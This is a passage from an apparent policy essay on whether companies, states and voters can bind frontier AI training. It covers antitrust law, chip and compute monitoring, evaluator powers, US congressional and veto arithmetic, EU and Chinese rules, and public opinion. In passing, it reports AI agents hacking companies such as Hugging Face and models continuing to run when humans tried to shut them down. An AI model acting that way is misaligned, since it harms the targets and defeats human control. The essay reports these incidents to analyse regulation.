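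This last comparison is good, but it applies to any agreement worth having. An arms-control treaty and a price-fixing ring both need a way to catch cheats, so we can't tell from the developers' wish for inspection which one they are forming.

Anthropic replies that the rules it supports fall on companies like itself. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile piece on a conservative site, quotes Amodei as saying that they apply "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". It objects that Anthropic's draft legislation sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, only 1% of the 10²⁷ or so that frontier models now take. The objection would be strong if compute were the only criterion, but Anthropic's June framework adds the condition on revenue or research spending, which excludes nearly every small company. The framework could still cover a well-funded newcomer that spent $1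 billion on research before earning anything, the kind of company most likely to challenge the incumbents.

The economist Alex Tabarrok offers a different reply, which UA.News summarises. He argues that industries usually capture their regulators over years and mostly in private, whereas the argument over AI is taking place in public, and the public distrusts the industry. His point is more reassuring about the essays than about the confidential draft bill.

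A cartel also has to keep out cheaper suppliers. Hot Air reports that a Chinese open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) ranked 0.6 points behind OpenAI's best model on one index in November, and that such models can be up to 30 times cheaper. If American developers slowed down merely to save money, they would risk losing customers to those models. The cartel theory therefore depends on the export controls as much as Amodei's own theory does, so his support for them doesn't favour either explanation.

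The details of the rules a developer supports are better evidence of its motives. A developer that wants time for safety should accept a rule that ends when safeguards are good enough, and should move the staff and computing power it saves into safety work. One that wants to save money would prefer fixed delays that nobody can shorten by improving their safeguards. Most of Amodei's proposals depend on the state of the safeguards, but the waiting period is closer to a fixed delay. A rule can also protect the public while enriching the companies it binds. The American Conservative itself mentions "bootleggers and Baptists", the coalition for closing bars on Sundays, in which the preachers were sincere even though the bootleggers profited.

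### What antitrust law allows

If the developers agreed among themselves on a slower pace, they might break the law, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and simple limits on output, as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. Courts judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

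A promise among rivals to slow down their development could count as a limit on output, in which case safety would be no defence. Even under the more flexible test, a safety argument might not help much. In a 1978 case that Holland & Knight cites, an association of engineers banned competitive bidding, arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for the public. Developers would face less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research and each decided its own timetable. Congress has given joint research protection that Holland & Knight calls partial.

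Amodei has asked for government mediation or an antitrust waiver to get round this. A waiver would make an agreement legal but not binding, because a developer that was free to join would normally be free to leave. A statute requiring every developer to slow down would solve both problems, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. They may also campaign for such a law together, because under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine the Sherman Act generally doesn't apply to joint lobbying, even by companies that hope to gain from the result.

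Antitrust law therefore gives developers an honest reason to ask for a statute instead of making a deal with each other, but also an excuse for not having made one. The excuse applies to a joint limit on the pace of training, but not to embedded evaluators, which Holland & Knight notes a company can admit without coordinating with anyone.

### Did they want the law, or settle for it?

Historians of the New Deal have argued over a similar question. Some prominent employers supported the Social Security Act of 1935, which created old-age pensions and a system of unemployment insurance. Swope was one of the businessmen on the council that advised Roosevelt's administration on the bill.

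The political scientist Peter Swenson argues in *Capitalists Against Markets* (2002) that important employers had an interest in the reform. Large firms that already paid for pensions and other benefits were losing business in the Depression to rivals that paid for none, and a compulsory system would impose similar costs on those rivals. Swenson thinks reformers designed the law with employers' interests in mind and expected many employers to support it after it passed. He doesn't claim that employers led the campaign.

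Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson replied in *Business Power and Social Policy* (2002) that this confuses what employers wanted with what they settled for. By 1935 the Depression had badly weakened business, and Roosevelt had large majorities in Congress. An employer who expected some law to pass had good reason to join the discussion and try to soften the law. His support shows only that he preferred one bill to the others on offer, and he may still have preferred no bill at all. They also argue that the businessmen who advised the government were unrepresentative. The National Association of Manufacturers opposed the bill.

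Both accounts could be right about different employers. For frontier developers, the dispute suggests asking when a company began to support binding rules, what rules it asked for when weaker ones were possible, and whether it accepts terms that burden it more than they burden its rivals.

Anthropic does fairly well on timing. Amodei asked a Senate committee for a "testing and auditing regime" in 2023, when a federal law was some way off. In June 2025 he opposed a Republican plan to ban state AI laws for ten years and asked for a federal duty to disclose safety practices, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. He argued that companies were already disclosing such things, but that their incentives might change as models grew more powerful. He published his September 2026 essay while President Trump was hostile to regulation.

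But the strongest proposals came later. The November essay appeared after the midterm elections, when Anthropic was preparing for Democrats to take control of Congress in January, as the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* observed. Hacker and Pierson would expect a company to make an offer at that point. Amodei would presumably say that the evidence had changed, since AI research had sped up and models had attacked real companies. The politics and the evidence changed in the same few months, so the dates alone aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

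OpenAI's record on timing is more uneven. In 2023 its leaders suggested that governments or companies might limit how fast capabilities grew at the frontier, as The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reported. In 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, a predecessor of SB 53 that would have required safety plans and allowed the state to sue over dangerous models. Google and Meta opposed it too, and the governor vetoed it. OpenAI said such rules should be federal, and it repeated in 2025 that federal policy should override the states. Its call for mandatory national rules in September 2026 is consistent with that position, but it came two months after its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, when Congress must have looked more likely to respond.

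Anthropic's record is weakest on whether it asked for stricter rules when it could have had looser ones. In 2024 it asked California's legislators to remove the parts of SB 1047 that let the state act before any harm had occurred. After they amended the bill, it said the benefits probably outweighed the costs, without fully endorsing it. In 2026 its own draft bill let the government step in early only if a disaster was close at hand. So on two occasions when Anthropic commented on or wrote legal text, it sought to limit the power to intervene early, which is the power it argues for most strongly in its November essay. A more charitable reading of the draft is that Anthropic wrote what a Republican Congress might pass, though a company that wanted stronger powers would usually start by asking for them.

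The evidence is mixed on whether binding rules would burden Anthropic more than its rivals. Embedded evaluators and internal risk assessments would burden it less, because it already has them in place. By contrast, the waiting period for models much more capable than earlier ones would hold back whichever developer was in front and let the others close the gap. Anthropic proposed this rule, which would hurt it more than most developers if it is in front, but help it if it is behind, as its critics say. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the 14 days that Anthropic has imposed on itself are too few to matter. But they aren't a fair measure of what it would accept from a law, because a conditionally willing developer will always do less alone than it would if every developer had to.

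Developers therefore differ in their willingness to be bound by law, and none is willing unconditionally. Anthropic appears willing to accept a federal law that binds its rivals equally, and it asked for one before it had to. It is less clear that it would accept a regulator with the power to stop it on suspicion. OpenAI seems willing to share a standard but has said little about who should enforce it. Google's position rests largely on one executive's brief endorsement. Meta has shown the least sign of wanting binding rules, and it has spent heavily on candidates who are unlikely to impose them.

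Sincere and strategic supporters of a bill will both praise it, so someone trying to pass it will have to tell them apart mostly by the clauses they ask for. The strategic supporter will ask for a higher threshold for blocking a model, a slower court procedure and a broader override of state laws, any of which can produce a law that rarely stops anything. In 1863 a group of English pottery owners petitioned for a law to restrict child labour because competition prevented them from acting alone, and a legislator could take them at their word and draft one. Bullock similarly proposes that someone write the strong federal bill that Amodei's essay describes, and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports the bill. He predicts that the company will oppose it, but says he would love to be wrong.

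## Whether states can and will bind frontier training

A developer that sincerely wants a binding rule still needs a state to enact and enforce it. States have legal authority that companies lack, but even a willing state may be unable to enforce a law it passed easily. The obstacles depend on the rule. To enforce a compute rule, officials mostly need to know about buildings and chips, whereas an evaluation rule requires expert staff and access to the model.

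### Following the chips

To enforce a compute rule, a state has to know where the chips are, notice large training runs on them, check what the developer ran, and penalise breaches. If, to use invented figures, it knows about 95% of the relevant chips, notices 90% of the large runs on them, and can establish what the developer ran in 80% of those cases, it will prove 68% of breaches (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8). If it then penalises 70% of the proven breaches, a developer that breaks the rule has a 48% chance of being penalised, and the penalty has to be more than twice the gain to deter a breach.

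The chips are easier to find because so few companies make them, as Koopmanschap and Barten explain in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, produces almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory. A government with influence over these suppliers can count new chips at the factory, before they spread around the world.

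Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an international agreement into three tasks: preventing the use of monitored chips to break the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing undeclared chips. They think monitoring known and new chips can work even if dangerous models come to need much less compute, since in the worst case a government can cut a facility's power or halt chip production. Finding undeclared chips is the first task to fail as compute needs fall, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings.

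The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It has identified the facilities for only 15% of them, though it looked only for large sites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 10,000 of them would need about eight years to reach the 10²⁷ operations of a current frontier model. Satellites are therefore good enough to find the facilities that train today's frontier models, but they would be much less useful if a dangerous model needed only a hundredth of that compute.

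A domestic regulator has an easier job than a treaty inspector because it already knows which companies matter, and its investigators can question their employees, electricity suppliers and auditors. It mostly needs to find out how companies are using the chips it already knows about.

### Tools that exist and tools on paper

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on AI hardware. The table lists the main ones by the step they would help with.

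| Step | Usable now | Needs engineering | Needs research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know where the chips are | Trade data, inspections | Chip registry, location checks | Location hardware that resists tampering |
| Notice large runs | Cloud billing records, power use, software that recognises training | Identity checks on cloud customers | Counters built into the chip |
| Check what the developer ran | Inspections | Reports from existing chip security features | Proof of training, reports covering a whole cluster |
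| Penalise or stop | Cutting off cloud access, export controls | Controls across the chipmaking supply chain | Off-switches built into the chip |

To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a coded challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a fast reply shows that the chip can't be far away. Several dozen servers might be enough, at a cost of under $1 million over several years. In proof of training, which is more ambitious, the developer saves snapshots of the model as it trains, and an inspector repeats some of the steps between snapshots to see whether the results match. Another system would require several governments to each approve a training run cryptographically. Ansari rates it as speculative because nobody has built a prototype.

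Even the usable tools need inspectors to check their warnings. In one test, software identified AI training with 95% accuracy, though nobody was trying to deceive it. Suppose a regulator screens 1,000 computing clusters, 20 of which are doing undeclared training, and the software classifies 95% of each group correctly. It would flag 19 of the 20 but also 49 of the other 980, so only 28% of its warnings would be correct.

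Ansari found that the rules in the EU, the US and the UK all relied on compute figures reported by the companies, with no independent technical way to check them. An inspector can compare a company's figures with its chip purchases and electricity bills, which should expose a large lie but not a small one.

The hardware also doesn't have to be tamper-proof. Ansari argues that for companies, cheating only has to cost more than complying. A government could defeat the protection on a few chips but would struggle to defeat it on thousands without leaving evidence. International nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard.

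### Thresholds and falling compute needs

Algorithms improve, so developers can reach a given level of capability with less and less compute. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject for himself, cites an estimate that the compute required halves about every eight months. If a capability takes C₀ operations today, then after t months it takes

C = C₀ × 2^(−t/8)

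A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, California's threshold, would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years, so California's law would no longer cover a new model with the same capability. Three months later, such a model would fall below the EU's threshold too.

Ansari estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers a growing number of models that are no longer near the frontier. Some researchers want the EU to raise its threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP for that reason. Raising it makes sense if the main danger comes from the newest and least understood models. But if the danger comes from a particular capability, such as help with biological weapons, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve.

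Chip-level enforcement may arrive too late to help with this. Ansari cites an estimate that counters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, or 5.5 to eight years in all. If the compute needed for today's capabilities halves every eight months, it would by then have fallen by a factor of between 300 and 4,000. Chipmaking may also have become too dispersed for a few governments to impose the counters. Ansari concludes that rules based only on training compute will eventually need support from tests of what models can do.

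### What each evaluator can demand

An evaluation rule does little unless evaluators have access to the model. The EU, Britain and the United States all have official evaluators, but their powers differ greatly. The American one, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has relied on voluntary agreements with developers.

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI |
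|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for its work | AI Act | Agreement with developers | Agreement with developers |
| Can demand documents | Yes | No | No |
| Can test without consent | Yes, for models the Act covers | No | No |
| Can penalise or restrict | Fines, corrective steps, limits on EU sales | No | No |

The EU's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). If a company's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 of the Act, request access to the model and its source code, and appoint independent experts to help.

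Access to a model doesn't always depend on legal power. In May 2026, before the EU's powers applied, the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model without getting access. The British institute had already tested it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. A developer may give access to testers who keep its secrets and help it find flaws, whatever their legal powers. But its consent is least dependable when the tests are likely to delay a valuable product.

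All three bodies could become more capable. The AI Office can recruit experts or hire outside ones, while the British institute and CAISI need their legislatures to pass statutes. The technical knowledge is still immature in all three places. OpenAI's testers, for example, couldn't tell whether Astra was safe. If the developer bears the burden of proof, a regulator can refuse permission after an inconclusive result without having to prove danger.

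### The president and the new Congress

President Trump is the biggest obstacle to a federal rule. After meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in September, he said the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. AP reports that he regards the industry as vital to global competition and the stock market. In March the White House asked Congress for laws on matters such as child safety, electricity costs and censorship, none of which would limit frontier training. Trump's position has softened a little, though. In 2025 he revoked the reporting duties his predecessor had imposed, but in 2026 he invited companies to submit models for review and signed the voluntary accord.

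Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections and will take over in January. They will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They don't yet agree on a bill. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the main proposals.

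The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June, had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, release or internal use if this "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Because the order covers development, it could stop training. Unlike Anthropic's draft bill, the Act wouldn't require a judge to issue the order. An "imminent" risk would still be hard to prove, because a developer could argue that a model in training is months away from harming anyone.

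The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress sets up an agency to protect the public. Its criteria for superintelligence include speeding up AI research, entering secured systems without authorisation, and continuing to operate when a human tries to shut it down. Models have already done some of these things, so the ban might cover existing systems if meeting one criterion were enough. If a model had to meet them all, the ban might take effect only when the danger was already severe.

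Other proposals, such as Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, fall between these two. The Act would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after certain catastrophic incidents. Such an order would come too late to prevent the first catastrophe, though it might limit the damage.

### The veto arithmetic

A Senate minority can usually block a bill because ending debate takes 60 votes. Democrats would need four Republicans to reach 60, and Trump could then veto the bill. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber.

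| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic seats | At least 259 | 56 |
| Votes to override if everyone votes | 290 | 67 |
| Republicans needed if every Democrat votes yes | Up to 31 (18% of 173) | 11 (25% of 44) |

An override would be harder in the Senate because a quarter of its Republicans would have to defy the president. Absences help slightly because an override needs two-thirds of the members voting. If 20 House Republicans didn't vote, for example, an override would take 277 votes, and Democrats would need 18 Republicans to join them instead of 31.

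Congress overrode only one of the ten vetoes Trump issued in his first term, on the annual defence bill, which both parties considered essential. An AI rule could have a better chance of becoming law if it were attached to such a bill. Lau and colleagues report that by December 2026, leaders of both House parties supported adding restrictions on chip exports to the new defence bill. But those restrictions would limit training abroad rather than in the United States.

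Democrats also have to decide how much to concede for Republican votes. Politico reported in November that Representative Lori Trahan was strengthening the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, its Republican author, who had not accepted her changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement. That may be better policy, but losing Obernolte would make it harder to attract 11 Republican senators. A new House caucus on AI safety has more than two dozen members from both parties, but even if all its Republicans supported such a bill, they would probably not be enough to override a veto.

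An override might still not bind anyone tightly. The FRONTIER Act would give the emergency power to the Secretary of Commerce, whom the president can dismiss, so a president who dislikes limits on AI could leave it unused. The bill's reporting and auditing duties would be more robust, since companies would have to fulfil them without waiting for an order. Congress could also rely less on the president by letting victims sue. Two bills, one of them from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, would make companies liable when their AI agents hack someone. Courts could then make companies pay damages whatever the president thought, though only after the harm had occurred.

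### State laws and the dispute over federal override

American states have moved faster than Congress. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to a summary of an article by Jonathan Tam, of the law firm Baker McKenzie. This goes further than California's law, which relies mainly on the framework each company writes for itself. Connecticut has passed a narrower law on internal risk reports and whistleblowers.

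These laws mostly require companies to disclose, report and submit to audits. None caps compute or requires a regulator's approval for a training run. But they show that legislatures can bind frontier developers on some points, and California did so even though several leading companies are based there.

The states may also become more willing to act. In November, Democrats won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and took the attorney general's office in five more states. Where the attorney general enforces a law, as with SB 53, who holds that office can determine whether the law has any effect.

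Congress could undo much of this by overriding the states. A company that dislikes following many different laws has good reason to want a single national one, but a weak national law that replaced stronger state laws would bind developers less. Trahan's version of the FRONTIER Act would override only state laws that are less strict. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a larger bill, so opposition to a blanket override has come from both parties. AP reported in December 2026 that members of Congress still hadn't agreed on the issue.

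State laws can also make a federal law more likely. Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits, told AP that state laws increase the pressure on Congress. If she is right, a state that could never regulate the whole industry by itself could still get Congress to try.

### The European Union's first use of its powers

The EU is more willing to bind frontier training than the US federal government, since it has already passed a binding law and begun to use it. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* to 24 August. In one set, the Office asked about security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. It sent another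 to more than 30 companies that hadn't published adequate summaries of their training data.

The EU AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information after deciding that the documents they volunteered about their hacking incidents were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers the incidents. If it covers only models on the EU market, the EU could investigate a model thoroughly but have no power over the training run that produced it.

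The EU's penalties are large by the standards of American state law. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $60 billion in annual revenue could therefore be fined $1.8 billion. With a 25% chance of detection, that would deter breaches worth up to $450 million, far less than 1% of Anthropic's market value, which is $13 billion. Losing access to the EU market could cost a company more, but the company could avoid that loss by keeping its most advanced model out of Europe and using it elsewhere.

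No fine or market restriction appears to have followed by early December. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that civil society groups were urging European leaders to support full enforcement, so they evidently didn't take it for granted. The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, though not those for frontier models. Europe has no frontier developer of its own to protect, which makes enforcement politically easier but also lets the companies keep most of their staff and chips beyond the AI Office's reach.

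### China's rules and the dialogue with Washington

China regulates AI services mainly when companies offer them to the public. Under measures in force since August 2023, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The measures exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China, which leaves much the same gap as the EU's law. Their purpose is largely political control of content. A national AI safety framework of September 2025 discusses loss of human control, but it is guidance rather than law.

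The Chinese state could probably bind its developers quickly if it wanted to. In 2020 its regulators halted the stock-market listing of the financial company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. It is much less clear whether the state wants to limit frontier training, and other countries would have few ways to check that it had done so.

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Beijing confirmed both and said the next round would be in November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Before that meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

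The November result was more modest. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Biden and Xi reached a similar understanding about the use of nuclear weapons in 2024, so the new agreement extends an existing principle, and it doesn't limit how either country trains its models. The incident channel may be more useful for future rules, since officials who regularly exchange information about failures could eventually agree on which kinds are dangerous.

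### Does rivalry make every state unwilling?

Europe, California, New York and Illinois have all passed binding laws on AI developers. Many people think no state will restrain its own developers because a rival state would then overtake it, but given these laws, that is not true of every state and every rule. It is much more plausible for rules that would slow down the countries with the leading developers.

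Carlsmith doubts that even these countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country rushes ahead and builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Let extinction have a value of 0 and survival in a world led by your country a value of 1 (these values are added here). Let v be the value of survival in a world led by your rival, and m the value of survival after both countries hold back.

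| | Your country rushes | Your country holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Rival rushes | 0.5 | 0.4v |
| Rival holds back | 0.5 | 0.9m |

If the rival rushes, your country does better by rushing too, assuming it gets there first and v is no more than 1. If the rival holds back, your country does better by holding back, provided m is above 0.56. Countries are therefore in the same assurance game as companies. Carlsmith warns that assuming the other side will cheat can be self-fulfilling.

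The conclusion depends heavily on how dangerous leaders think AI is. Suppose a president puts the chance of extinction at 5% if his country rushes and 1% if both countries hold back. Holding back is then better only if he values the shared outcome at more than about 96% (0.95/0.99) of an outcome led by his own country, and few leaders would. Carlsmith accepts that a government that thinks the risks are unreal may race whatever its rival does. Rivalry therefore makes such a government unwilling to hold back, but evidence about the danger could change its mind even if the rivalry stayed the same.

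Trump's own view of the race also weakens the case against modest rules. He said in September that the United States led China by at least a year. One 90-day delay would use up about a quarter of a 12-month lead, and four would use up all of it. Losing a quarter might be acceptable for the sake of safety. But in one November index, a Chinese model was almost level with OpenAI's best, and a lead that small leaves little room for any delay. A government that cites the race as a reason to reject a rule should say how big it thinks the lead is.

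### Whether political will can change quickly enough

Carlsmith thinks people judge the prospects for restraint too much by current politics. As AI affects more lives and evidence of danger builds up, governments may become willing to do things that look impossible now. He borrows the example of the Second World War from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The Allies mobilised between 60 and 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. If superintelligence threatens everyone's life, humanity should be capable of an effort that size.

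The Allied war effort in the Second World War is good evidence that states can do enormous things when they are frightened enough, but weaker evidence that they can restrain themselves. The Allies faced an enemy that had already attacked, and they built weapons as fast as they could, including the atomic bomb. A government frightened by advanced AI might likewise start a crash programme to build it. The Chemical Weapons Convention and international nuclear inspections, which Carlsmith mentions as existing mechanisms, are closer precedents for restraint, although neither had to control a technology that leading companies expected to earn them trillions of dollars.

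Political will shifted in 2026, though by less than Carlsmith has in mind. Some Republicans in Congress joined Democrats in proposing to slow AI development, and Trump accepted some voluntary oversight. A worse incident might move both much further. But an agency can't recruit hundreds of evaluators in the month after a disaster, so governments would have to build the ability to slow AI development before they were willing to use it. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes", and it may be easier to win support for than slowing development, since it burdens developers very little at first.

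Carlsmith is more hopeful about domestic rules than international ones, partly because approving new models would be harder internationally. A domestic regulator can read a company's secrets in confidence and then decide whether to let it proceed. An international body would need staff whom both Washington and Beijing trusted, and each government would expect its secrets to leak to the other. They could agree on a halt more easily than on the terms for ending one. Carlsmith also worries that enforcement strong enough to detect secret research everywhere could concentrate dangerous amounts of power. For that reason, someone could reasonably favour domestic rules and oppose a global regime.

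### Could one state bind the frontier alone?

The United States comes closest to being able to bind frontier training, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all American. A federal statute on training and internal use could cover most of the current frontier without any other country's agreement, but it couldn't stop foreign developers from catching up. Carlsmith calculates that if the leader stopped and a rival with 10% of its compute carried on, algorithmic progress would let the rival catch up in a little over two years. The margin of error in the underlying estimate gives a range of about 17 months to four years. Progress might slow if the leader's researchers stopped contributing to it, or speed up if AI systems took over more of the research.

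Washington could lengthen that period by restricting chips, but it hasn't used this power consistently. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to records that a Republican committee chairman released in November. Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million frontier chips to China, so if the two figures count similar chips, delivering them all would have increased China's stock by nearly 80%. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had stopped shipping the chip model concerned. In November the department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips abroad. Very strict controls could also backfire by speeding up China's own chip industry, according to one model that Ansari cites.

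No other government could do as much alone as the US federal government. California can impose evaluation and reporting duties on most of the same companies, but Congress could override them. The EU can deny companies access to its market, but that would not stop them from training models elsewhere. The Netherlands and Taiwan could disrupt the supply of new chips, but the millions already installed would keep running, and both countries depend on American protection. China can bind only its own developers.

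A federal law would still achieve a lot in the years before foreign developers caught up. American developers could use that time for safety work, and the US government could offer to extend its limits if China adopted similar ones. The offer would be more credible if the US already had a working inspectorate, because China could see how the limits operated before agreeing to anything.

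## Whether voters, local communities and employees can bring binding rules about

The US government could impose binding rules on most current frontier AI training, but President Trump doesn't want to, and Congress may lack the votes to overrule him. People outside government can still try to pressure politicians to act. Voters can withhold their votes, towns can withhold building land, and employees can withhold their work. Campaign groups have very little to withhold, so they mostly try to persuade the other three groups to use their leverage.

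### What voters tell pollsters

In September 2026 the news agency AP and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, polled Americans on the speed of AI development. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% said it was too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said it was too fast. About eight in ten adults also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

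None of the three answers on speed mentions a law. The public also held this opinion before the hacking incidents that came to light over the summer. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% said "too quickly" in February and 16% weren't sure. The two polls used different wording, so the comparison is rough, but the incidents that alarmed Congress seem to have barely changed the public's view of the pace.

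Support for a particular remedy depends a lot on how the question is asked. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports a Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, in which 68% supported pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence, and 25% were opposed. In a survey by the campaign group Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers could prove their systems safe. But when Public First, polling over 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico, asked them to choose between a pause and continuing for the sake of the benefits, only 45% to 51% chose the pause. People are probably more willing to back a pause when they aren't reminded of the benefits they might give up.

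Very few of the 2,051 adults in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) wanted to stop AI completely. Most wanted it to slow down, yet most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. These wishes conflict if America loses its lead by slowing down. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported that when Reuters and Ipsos made 1,277 adults choose, 73% put safe development first and 23% put staying ahead first. A legislator could fairly cite these polls in support of mandatory testing, but they are weaker support for a long halt.

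### From an opinion to a vote

People who tell a pollster they support binding rules may not vote on that basis, because doing so could mean giving up a candidate they prefer on every other issue.

The best evidence that AI affected votes comes from an NBC exit poll in November 2026. In that poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial" factor in their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" one, for the widely reported total of 56%. Because the question combined the two subjects, someone worried about an electricity bill and someone worried about human extinction could both have answered "crucial". Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* describes the question as being about data centres alone.

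Voters could also call several issues major. Roughly nine in ten called government corruption major in the exit poll that CBS News (2026) published, and when voters had to pick one issue, the economy came first. Before the election, 44% of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote, which put it eleventh of 16 issues in Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). So AI probably mattered to many people's votes, but it decided far fewer than 56% of them.

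Politicians care most about the voters who will switch. Suppose 64% of a district's voters think AI is moving too fast, and 2% of those (an invented figure), or 1.3% of the electorate, would leave the incumbent for a rival over it. Each switch takes a vote from the incumbent and gives it to the rival, so the incumbent's margin shrinks by about 2.6 points. An incumbent who won by ten points can ignore that, but if 10% of the concerned voters would switch, the margin shrinks by about 13 points, which almost no incumbent can ignore. Campaigners may therefore gain more by making some of the majority care intensely than by enlarging the majority.

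Voters also need to see a difference between the candidates on training rules. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. If the candidates look the same on training rules, even a voter who cares only about that issue can't use it to reward or punish either of them.

Little of the anger about data centres appears to be about AI training. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey that asked a national sample of 1,000 adults to explain their opposition in their own words. 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs, while only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. Attitudes to AI and to data centres are still related. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found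 that people who expect AI to do more harm than good oppose having a data centre nearby, while those who expect it to help society are more open to one. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls data centres a "convenient proxy" for larger debates about the future.

Voters who oppose data centres for local reasons can still affect training rules, because the candidates they elect may also want to limit training. William Lawrence won a House seat in Michigan after campaigning mainly against local data centres, and he also wants a pause in AI development. Abdul El-Sayed, the state's new senator, proposes to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, as Crowell & Moring notes. Some of their voters were presumably thinking about water and power bills.

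In some places voters can legislate for themselves. In California, a proposed statute goes on the ballot if its supporters collect signatures equal to 5% of the votes cast in the last election for governor. If it passes, the legislature generally can't amend it without voters' approval. An evaluation rule passed this way would avoid the legislative bargaining that weakened SB 53. But it would be hard to correct if the tests it named became obsolete, so a sensible measure would let an agency choose the tests. Congress could override it, as it could any state law. Neither New York nor the country as a whole has an equivalent process, but most of the leading developers have their headquarters in California, which gives its voters unusual power over them.

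### What the data-centre measures control

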